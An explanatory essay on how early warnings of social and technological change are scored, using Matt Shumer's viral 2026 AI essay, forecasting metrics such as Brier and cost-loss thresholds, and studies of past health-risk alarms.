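# Early warnings of large social and technological change: how they are judged, why alarm fades, and what this means for forecasts of AI progress

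## What an early warning claims, and the ways it can be wrong

An early warning is a public claim that a harmful or disruptive change is likely and that people should act now. Scientists, politicians, campaigners and company founders have issued such warnings about famine, air war, epidemics, pollution and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). The most ambitious warnings are about a transition, meaning a large and lasting change in how a society works, whether abrupt or gradual. Some warnings came true, some did not, and many were partly right. The partly right ones are the hardest to judge.

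In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Fortune ran an abridgement the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). In it, Shumer asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed like a crank. About three weeks later, Covid had upended daily life. Shumer thought AI had reached the same stage, when the danger "seems overblown" to most people, and that the coming change would be much bigger than Covid.

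The essay received more than 55 million views on X in 24 hours, according to Kahn's *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (2026), and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later total of over 80 million. But QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) describes X's metrics as not always reliable, and people can view a post without reading it. The technology writer Om Malik wrote in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) that he needed a dozen attempts to get through the text, and he guessed that very few people had finished it.

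### Five claims in one

A warning like Shumer's makes several claims: what will happen, how likely it is, when it will happen, how large it will be, and what people should do now. Most critics accepted one or two of these claims and attacked the rest, so a single verdict on the essay would hide much of the disagreement.

Shumer predicted that AI would take over most of the work people do on computers. His evidence was his own job, where he would describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and come back to a finished program that needed no corrections. He argued that programmers had felt this first and that lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers would feel it next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and complained that it offered no data on errors, but conceded that the newest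 systems could do more unsupervised. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, disputed the claim that other work would follow programming. AI companies can train coding systems by automated trial and error because a program that fails its tests is plainly bad, but nobody has an equivalent test for a legal argument or a treatment plan. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to compare its models with human experts, the experts agreed with one another about the quality of the AI's work only about 71% of the time.

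Shumer was most specific about dates. In passages of the full text reproduced by the conservative news site Hot Air, he relied on METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, in human working time. METR's figure for a model from November 2025 was nearly five hours, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months. Shumer extrapolated that AI would work alone for days within a year, for weeks within two years and on month-long projects within three. His arithmetic is roughly right. At that rate, five hours becomes about 16 after one year, 54 after two and 177 after three, which is two, seven and twenty-two working days. Marcus objected to the measure because it marks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a business that needs reliable work would have to wait longer than the trend suggests.

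A capability also arrives before its effects do. Shumer wrote that the ability to cause massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026 and would then take time to spread through the economy. Several critics expected a much longer delay. In SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*, the company's founder, Paul Roetzer, predicted that resistance inside organisations would hold back adoption even while the technology kept to Shumer's pace. Nicolle Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, likewise accepted that capability was growing rapidly but pointed out that electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing. Kahn's position was closer to Shumer's than his tone suggested. He expected AI to transform knowledge work by 2029, which falls within the one to five years that Shumer attributed to AI developers. They differed more over how complete the change would be, as Kahn expected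 many professionals to keep their jobs and gain an assistant.

The Covid comparison made this disagreement about size worse. Shumer repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. John Coogan replied in *AI Is Not Covid* that it made sense to warn everybody at once about a virus because it could infect anyone at any time, whereas better coding tools would hit some trades hard and barely affect others. Patients, for example, would still want a surgeon to operate on them. Coogan expected bottlenecks and time to adjust. Such a change could eventually be as large as a pandemic without ever feeling like a lockdown.

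Shumer put no probability on the whole picture. He wrote as if reporting a fact and denied that he was making predictions, since his own job had already changed. After the reaction he sounded less sure. In a follow-up that appears in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he wrote that people had a right to know even if there was only a small chance of events unfolding as he expected, and he acknowledged that the strange new world might not come at all. In an interview excerpt in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, he defends the warning "even if there is a 20% chance". He meant the 20% as a level of risk at which he would still have thought the warning worth giving, not as his estimate.

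Shumer's recommendations were modest. He advised readers to pay $20 a month for the best available model, use it for an hour a day, build up savings, be careful about new debt and rethink the career advice they gave their children. The policy analysts Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed that AI could do complex work at record speed but rejected almost everything else in his essay. They compared it to Chicken Little's warning that the sky was falling, and worried that public fear was pressing legislators to restrict AI. They would rather he had promoted tax credits for AI training and laws protecting access to AI tools.

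Others saw the warning as an advertisement. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* includes the reaction of Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, who mocked Shumer for selling AI tools while telling people that their only way out was to buy AI tools. Shumer had also apologised in 2024 after independent researchers failed to reproduce the results he announced for his own model. More prominent figures face the same suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, advised people to ignore chief executives on the subject of jobs because they gain from making their products look powerful. A seller's motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Malik noted that the critics also had books and newsletters to sell. Some of the advice is useful even if the forecast is wrong, since savings help anyone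 who loses a job.

Older warnings could also be right about an event but wrong about its size. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombers later devastated Dresden and Tokyo, but Baldwin had greatly overestimated the destruction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts the war's toll at around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century.

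A pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time is harder to judge. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists it among panics that all proved wrong, because Covid killed 7 million people over three years. But the prediction was partly right, since a deadly pandemic did begin within about a year. Its error about the death toll is also smaller than the 7 million figure suggests, because that figure counts only reported deaths, and estimates from excess mortality are at least twice as high.

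### Five outcomes

Once the date has passed, the result usually falls under one of five headings.

| Outcome | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The harm arrives roughly when and as the warner described | A forecaster warns of afternoon storms, and it storms at three o'clock |
| Miss | A harmful change arrives without a warning, or after warnings that nobody acted on | A pipe bursts overnight and floods a kitchen, and nobody had noticed the rust |
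| False alarm | The harm does not happen, and would not have happened without the warning | Burnt toast sets off a smoke detector |
| Premature warning | The warner is right about the change but puts it too early | A mechanic gives a car battery until Christmas, and it dies the following autumn |
| Averted outcome | The harm does not happen because people acted on the warning | A neighbour points out that a driver has left the headlights on; the driver turns them off, and the car starts in the morning |

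The same case can be both a hit and a miss. Suppose a dentist warns a patient for two years about a decaying tooth, the patient does nothing, and the tooth has to come out. The dentist's prediction was a hit, but for the patient the episode was a miss, because the warning did no good. We call a warning a hit based on the claim alone, but a miss based on both the claim and the response, so a society with excellent forecasters can still have many misses.

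Other cases are hard to tell apart. The predicted event fails to happen after both a false alarm and an averted outcome, so distinguishing them means judging what would have happened without the warning, which is often open to dispute. A premature warning looks like a false alarm until the change arrives, and if the warner never named a date, people can argue indefinitely about which it was. Shumer's statement that no computer-based work is safe "in the medium term" has this weakness. His forecast that AI would work alone for days within a year has a deadline, so it can be tested if people first agree on how often the AI has to succeed.

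### Forecast, warning and alarm

A forecast gives a probability for an event, such as a 20% chance of frost tonight. A warning is a call to act, such as "cover the plants". Alarm is the worry, attention and readiness to act that the warning produces. People often confuse the three, and then take a frost-free night as proof that the forecast was bad, or a neighbour's panic as proof that it was good.

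A gardener who covers the plants whenever there is a 20% chance of frost will do so unnecessarily about four times in five. This may still be sensible, because covering the plants takes much less effort than replacing them. Shumer's remark about a 20% chance follows the same logic, by which one quiet year would not show that he was wrong to give a warning. But someone who warns on this basis should tell readers the probability. Shumer's text sounded close to certain, and his readers heard about small chances only afterwards.

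The alarm a warning causes depends on much besides its content. Shumer said the reaction was far more extreme than he expected. Seven months later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and the post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with a nearly identical resignation post from 2024 by Jan Leike of OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people meet it, whatever the evidence. Cascades can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the size of a warning's audience doesn't show whether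 the warning is right.

The columnist Megan McArdle, whom Mediaite also quotes, took the opposite view of Shumer's essay, which he had written with AI's help. She argued that if machine-written text could convince so many people that AI would be hugely disruptive, that was itself evidence of disruption. The response to the essay is some evidence that AI can help write persuasive prose, but it has little bearing on when accountants will lose their jobs.

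Sceptics also make forecasts. Ed Zitron, an early critic of Shumer's essay, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu compared that remark with Meta's accounts, which show that revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

### Two opposed intuitions

Shumer's comparison with February 2020 is persuasive because of a common belief that societies ignore true warnings. On this view, informed people warn of a danger, others laugh at them, and the public takes the danger seriously too late. Covid fits the pattern well. Scientists had predicted for years that a virus of this kind would cause a pandemic, and governments were still unprepared.

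The opposite belief, that societies are constantly frightened by false warnings, is just as common. Palladium lists popular fears since the end of the First World War, including radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and a planet too hot for human life, and notes that civilisation has survived. The CSIS commentary treats AI as the newest entry in such a list. People who hold this view tend to think that repeated warnings about AI have already lost credibility.

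Both beliefs rest on skewed samples. After a disaster, people look for someone who predicted it and usually find one, but nobody looks for the equally confident people whose disasters never came, so ignored prophets seem common. A list of failed apocalypses can't include one that fully succeeded, because nobody would be left to compile it. Such a list can also mix false alarms with disasters that were averted. For example, some of the people who warned about pollution may have been right. Palladium counts industrial pollution among the dooms that did not arrive, but in the same passage attributes the cleaner air and water to scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills, which most wealthy countries made compulsory during the 1970s.

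The two beliefs lead to opposite advice. If people mostly ignore true warnings, those who see a danger should speak earlier and more loudly, but louder warnings will do harm if people mostly panic over false ones. A society could also make both mistakes at once, over different dangers. Anecdotes about Covid or the population bomb cannot show which mistake is more common. To find out, we would need to count warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out and record what people did in response.

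## How to score a warning

Meteorologists developed many of the tools for scoring warnings, because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who warns of a social or technological transition may wait decades to learn the outcome of a single forecast, so the tools work less well for such warnings.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities on wet days than on dry ones.

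The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared gap between the stated probability, q, and the outcome:

- (1 − q)² if the event happens
- q² if it does not

Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose three forecasters consider the same five hazards, each forecaster gives all five the same probability, and one hazard turns out to be real.

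| Probability given to every hazard | Score on the one that happens | Score on each of the other four | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The forecaster who said 90% did best on the hazard that struck and by far the worst overall.

The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Aldous (2019) explains in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that a forecaster who states q when the true probability is p can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance and is the same for everyone, while the second is zero only when q equals p. A warner who correctly believes the risk is 20% but says 50% to get attention should expect to score 0.09 worse than by saying 20%.

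Luck affects forecasters' scores more than skill does over a few questions, and it still matters over a hundred. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points had only about a 75% chance of beating one who was off by 15. Aldous then simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate. The very best contestants never won, because they all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many slightly worse forecasters made errors that happened to improve their scores. The simulation exaggerates the problem, since it assumes that contestants make independent mistakes, and real people working from the same news tend to err together. In real tournaments, the top performers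 have stayed accurate in later years. Even so, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who want to find talent to ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months. A person who has issued one warning about one transition has no comparable record, whether or not the warning proves correct.

Judging forecasters only on disasters that happened can reward exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared an ideal forecaster, who used all the available information, with an "extremist" who added the same large amount to every ideal forecast. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, about ten times the ideal forecaster's 0.67. But in the 5% of cases with the most extreme outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The public makes this kind of selection when it celebrates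 whoever predicted a financial crash.

In *False Warnings*, Fels (1968) argued that forecasters deserve less credit for calling recessions correctly if they did so by ignoring the risk of false warnings. Around 1962, one business publication confidently forecast for 13 months that the economy was about to peak. If a peak had come, the publication's forecasts would have scored 80 to 100 out of 100 on Fels's scale because they were so certain.

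### Checking a date before it arrives

A forecast that a change will probably come "by 2035" can be tested well before 2035 if the forecaster gives a probability for each year along the way. Suppose two people both give the change a 50% chance by the end of 2035, but one gives it 5% by the end of 2028 and the other 40%. If 2028 ends without the change, their Brier scores for that year are 0.0025 and 0.16. If the change has come, the scores are 0.90 and 0.36. Adding up such scores over every possible date gives the continuous ranked probability score, and Lerch and colleagues describe the same method for amounts, such as inflation. The score for a single early year proves little, but scores for several years can show that a forecaster habitually expects things too soon.

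Forecasters should also revise their dates in a consistent way. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a tourist who arrives at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. Buses come every half hour, but only 60% of routes still run that late. If no bus has come by 11:45, the chance that one will arrive before midnight has fallen from 60% to 43%, while the chance of one in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%. By 11:55, both chances are 20%. A tourist who still says 60% at that point needs new evidence, such as approaching headlights. Someone who predicts a transition within ten years and repeats the prediction with equal confidence nine years later also needs new evidence.

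Readers can also check a warning against events that should happen before the main one it predicts. Shumer's forecast that AI would work alone for days within a year is a step towards his larger claim about jobs, and it can be checked sooner. If the forecast fails, the larger claim is weaker. Success would support the claim somewhat, though AI could do long tasks without replacing many accountants.

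Researchers have also tried to assess forecasters before any outcome is known. Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, according to *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), but it takes a long time to measure. One substitute is proxy scoring, which compares each person's forecast with the average of a large group. It works because crowds are usually fairly accurate, but it would give a bad score to a lone warner who was right. A one-hour test described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy across a wide range of questions. Such a test can suggest whom to listen to, but it can't show that a particular date is correct.

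Lead time matters too. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* treats timing as part of a forecast's quality, so a sales forecast with a 1% error is better if it is made a year ahead. An ordinary Brier score does not account for timing, so unless everyone answers on the same day, those who wait until the signs are obvious can easily get the better score. This is a serious flaw when scoring warnings, because their purpose is to give people time to act.

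### Why most warnings of rare hazards are false

Suppose people raise concerns about 100 possible hazards, of which 10 are real. Experts flag 80% of the real hazards and 20% of the others, which produces 8 true warnings and 18 false ones. Only 8 of the 26 warnings, or 31%, are true, although the experts judged 80 of the 100 cases correctly.

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there were so many more unreal hazards than real ones. If only 1 hazard in 100 were real, about 4% of the same screen's warnings would be true. The screen is still informative. In the original example, a flag raises the chance that a hazard is real from 10% to 31%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to under 3%, so it would be a mistake to reject the screen just because it produced 18 false alarms.

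The 10% base rate in this example is invented. Meteorologists can count past cases of a familiar hazard, such as a tornado, but nobody has a comparable count for transitions, and the base rate depends heavily on which cases people include. A list of every technology that somebody once called revolutionary would give a low base rate, while a list of technologies that had already spread through several industries would give a higher one.

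### How likely a harm must be

The gardener's reasoning about frost generalises to a simple rule. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't loses pL on average, where p is the probability of the harm. Precaution is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, which is called the cost-loss threshold.

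If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $20, the threshold for warning is 5%. When a perfectly calibrated warner gives warnings at exactly that probability, 19 in 20 will be false, though all of them were justified. The warner's overall record will look better, because some warnings will concern more probable harms. If the probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 100%, a little under half of all warnings above 5% would be false.

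Roulston and Smith (2004) applied the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimated that six villagers running uphill for an hour at $10 each would cost $60, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. On those figures, the boy should have called for help whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, even though up to 90% of his calls might have been false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

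The rule assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. People disagree about C and L as much as about p. A campaigner can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, and an industry can argue against almost any precaution by exaggerating its cost.

Lowering the threshold catches more real hazards but causes more false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) illustrates this with approximate figures for skilled forecasters. When they catch 50% of real events, they also raise false alarms on 16% of non-events. The false alarm rate rises to 50% when they catch 84% of real events, and to 90% when they catch 99%. The table applies these rates to the 100 hazards above, with precaution again costing 1 per hazard.

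| Policy | Real hazards caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Total cost if each loss is 20 | Total cost if each loss is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| Warn reluctantly | 5 | 14 | 119 | 44 |
| Warn fairly readily | 8.4 | 45 | 85 | 61 |
| Warn at almost anything | 9.9 | 81 | 93 | 91 |
| Always warn | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The cheapest of these policies produces more than five false alarms for every hazard it catches when each loss is 20, but misses half the real hazards when each loss is 5. The forecasters are equally skilled in both cases, so we can't judge from their false alarms alone whether they chose a sensible threshold. More skilled forecasters can catch the same share of hazards with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that ordinary forecasters who caught 50% of real events would raise false alarms on 31% of non-events, about twice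 the rate for skilled ones.

The best threshold also depends on whether people continue to obey warnings. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that obeys fewer warnings as the threshold falls. When precautions are cheap, the best threshold in their simplest version was about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. They chose the relationship between threshold and obedience for its simplicity, so the match is weak evidence that the Met Office's threshold was right. Experiments and records are needed to establish how people actually respond to false alarms.

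### When nothing happens again and again

The blogger Scott Alexander discusses repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who takes growing doses of an untested drug. The doctor says 100 mg might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, even though the doctor never claimed that any particular dose would kill. The patient then takes 1,000 mg and dies.

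Alexander sees the same mistake in arguments about arming Ukraine, where commentators reasoned that because Russia had not used nuclear weapons after the last few deliveries, it never would. He also sees it in the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Critics of the bill said that safety advocates had worried about one size of AI model after another, each of which had turned out to be safe. Alexander replied that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, so each new size was worth checking even if the first few checks found nothing.

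Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to lie at any one of ten steps. This gives 20 equally likely worlds, ten of them safe and ten with the danger at a different step in each. The first step is fatal in one of the 20 worlds, a risk of 5%. Five safe steps rule out five of the dangerous worlds, leaving 15 worlds, of which five are dangerous. The chance that the danger exists has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the sixth step is fatal in one of the 15 remaining worlds, so the risk of the next step has risen from 5% to 6.7%.

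| Safe steps so far | Chance that the danger exists | Risk of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

This is the same calculation as in the bus-stop example. Falk and colleagues give the general formula. If someone starts with belief b that the danger will occur in one of n steps, then after i safe steps the risk at the next step is b/(n − ib). Their belief that the danger is still to come is that risk multiplied by the number of steps left, n − i.

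The doctor and the patient could both be partly right, because the patient has good reason to doubt that the drug is dangerous at all and the doctor has good reason to worry more about the next dose. With a cost-loss threshold of 5%, precaution only breaks even at the first step but is clearly worthwhile at the sixth. But Alexander goes too far when he says that such a warning does not count as a failed prediction, because each safe step is some evidence against the danger. In his own Ukraine example, three quiet deliveries lower belief in a 2% risk per delivery from 50% to 48.5%.

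The rising risk depends on assumptions that a sceptic can reject. In the example, the danger must lie within ten steps if it exists, so each safe step leaves fewer steps where it could be. If a real danger would instead have a 10% chance of striking at every step, without limit, then after five safe steps belief in it falls to 37% and the risk of the next step falls from 5% to 3.7%. If a real danger would probably strike early, with a 50% chance at the first step, 25% at the second and so on, the next-step risk falls from 25% to 1.5%. But if everyone agrees that the danger must exist somewhere in the ten steps, the risk doubles from 10% to 20%. The drug fits this last case, because every substance is poisonous at some dose. Whether AI does too is much of what the two sides disagree about, so the drug analogy can't settle the question.

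Alexander himself exempts a character called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes this more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her, and they should count more the more confident she was. A 5% risk at each of five elections implies a 77% chance that all five pass without the predicted disaster, while a 90% risk at each implies a chance of one in 100,000. In one of Alexander's examples, a person who half believed a warner's 90% estimate should cut their own estimate from 45% to 0.09% after three terms without the disaster.

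Repeated failure should therefore discredit a warner who was very confident each time, or who keeps adding steps. In the ten-step example, belief in the danger reaches zero after the tenth safe step, and anyone who then adds an eleventh should give a new reason for it. Warners who never give a probability are harder to judge. Fels complained that forecasters tended to take refuge in ambiguity, and cited a publication that described the slowdown of 1956 as a "friendly" recession.

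### The dispute over extreme events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community and used Brier scores to identify superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, thinks such scores are useless for the events that matter most. The two began as co-authors, warning in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) that people often confuse yes-or-no predictions with real exposures, in which the size of the loss varies.

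Taleb gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1 and a 30% chance of dropping by 10. Predicting a fall would usually be wrong, but betting on one would make money on average. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) concludes that calibration is a poor guide to real outcomes except in narrow bets, especially when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total harm. A "collapse" or "disaster" then has no typical size, so its probability leaves out most of what people need to know.

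In a common model of fat tails, the chance of a loss greater than K is proportional to K^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Losses above K then average K × α/(α − 1). If α is 3, pandemics that kill more than a million people kill 1.5 million on average. If α is 1.15, they kill 7.7 million. Two forecasters using these values could agree on a 1% chance of passing a million deaths, both be perfectly calibrated, and still differ fivefold about the expected harm.

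When α is 1 or less, the average has no finite value. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, say that pandemics fall in this range. The average death toll can't literally be infinite, since a pandemic can't kill more people than there are, but averages from past pandemics could badly understate the risk. They call the use of tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade". They also argue that a warning meant to change what people do shouldn't be graded on its accuracy. Their example is US health official Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day.

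Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never tried to measure extreme risks. Their tournaments used questions that could be resolved quickly and that experts had judged neither too easy nor too hard, with probabilities between 10% and 90%. They conceded that their methods would probably help less as events became rarer, and that nobody had tested at what point they would stop helping. But they also argued that Taleb's position requires judgements of probability, whether or not anyone writes them down, because he accepts that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous and these have to be separated from the serious ones. Without such judgements, anybody with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider. They asked what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

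Tetlock's side regarded the two approaches as complementary. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected that too in *The Probability Conflation*. They wrote that when a distribution becomes more lopsided, the chance of passing a threshold can fall while the expected harm beyond it rises, because fewer cases pass the threshold but those that do can be much larger. They concluded that skill at predicting that chance gives no information about the expected harm. They also doubted that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

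That conclusion is too strong. Expected harm beyond a threshold is the probability of passing it multiplied by the average harm when that happens, so doubling the probability doubles the expected harm if the average stays the same. Taleb's side is right that the average may change and needs a separate estimate. The cost-loss rule likewise needs both p and L. The rule also shows why the two sides' examples point in different directions. A move from 15% to 17% matters only to people whose threshold lies between those figures, whereas a move from 1% to 10% crosses many thresholds, including the 5% one in the earlier example.

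The Brier score also gives little weight to errors in forecasting rare disasters. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain that a version of it equals the average value of a forecast to users whose cost-loss thresholds are spread evenly from zero to 100%. The thresholds for decisions about catastrophes are close to zero, so these decisions hardly affect the average. If the true risk is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds only about 0.00008 to the expected penalty, yet anyone with a threshold of 0.5% would wrongly skip the precaution. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such cases, because it heavily penalises a forecaster who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened.

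Forecasters could also give probabilities for several thresholds, such as one million, ten million and a hundred million deaths, which would show how quickly they think the probability falls as severity rises. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every forecast, including those for quiet years, while giving extra weight to the extreme thresholds. Taleb objects that only an infinite series of yes-or-no bets could fully reproduce an open-ended loss, but a few thresholds would still be more informative than one. There would still be too few cases to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. At a true risk of 1% a year, a century of forecasts would contain about one event.

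## What happened after past warnings about hazards

Nobody has a complete list of past warnings, but several researchers have checked collections of them to see which came true. Nearly all of these warnings were about particular hazards, such as a pesticide, a drug or a flu virus, and few were about changes that would transform a whole society. The results vary widely, mainly because the researchers found their cases in different ways.

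### Thirty-one health alarms

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, re-examined 31 warnings about the health risks of technology that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971. He took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Grantome's summary of his research grant describes a pool of more than 40 case studies. The cases he used included asbestos, DDT, thalidomide, X-rays and oral contraceptives, according to *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), RFF's announcement of a seminar he gave.

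Mazur first judged each warning true or false by what scientists had learned in the decades since. He then looked for differences between the two groups that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the start, such as who raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it.

According to J. W. Anderson's review in *Resources* of the book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were true and 13 were false. The best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of health scares. Those that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to publicise were true about as often as the rest.

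Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* fails both of Mazur's useful tests. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist, and her readers remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. The tests give some evidence of whether a warning is true, but someone who relied on them alone would have dismissed one of the most important environmental warnings of the century.

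The share of true warnings, 58%, is also uncertain. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because Lawless collected alarms that had become famous. He had no reason to include false alarms that scientists dismissed within a week, or true ones that nobody noticed. A reviewer in the journal Choice, quoted by the publisher, observed that no comparable study exists of warnings that were unheeded and unhyped but later proved true. This selection weakens the finding about hype in particular, because even the least publicised of the 31 alarms had attracted enough attention for Lawless to find it.

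### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) started instead with warnings that critics had already called false. These critics say that the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it, leads to needless regulation. The three researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples, and accepted only four of the 88 they found as real false alarms.

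They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on international scientific panels, then on national agencies, and on individual studies only if neither had reviewed the question. A later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, includes the full list, which breaks down as follows.

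| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted against a risk that did not exist | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

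The 28 real risks are the most useful result, because critics had cited all of them as examples of overreaction. For instance, two books from the 1990s claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that most forests seemed unharmed, but that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir in the east and might damage more forests if pollution did not fall.

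The figure of four false alarms is much less informative because it leaves out false warnings that governments did not act on. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, for example, but the case does not count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though many British parents refused it. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain ones were false, the total would be 47, just over half of the list. That is too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, but the true number could be almost anywhere between 4 and 47.

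Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the criteria could classify even non-existent risks as "real". According to Cox, the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox also objected that they counted the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Some entries on the list support this complaint. For example, the 28 real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe.

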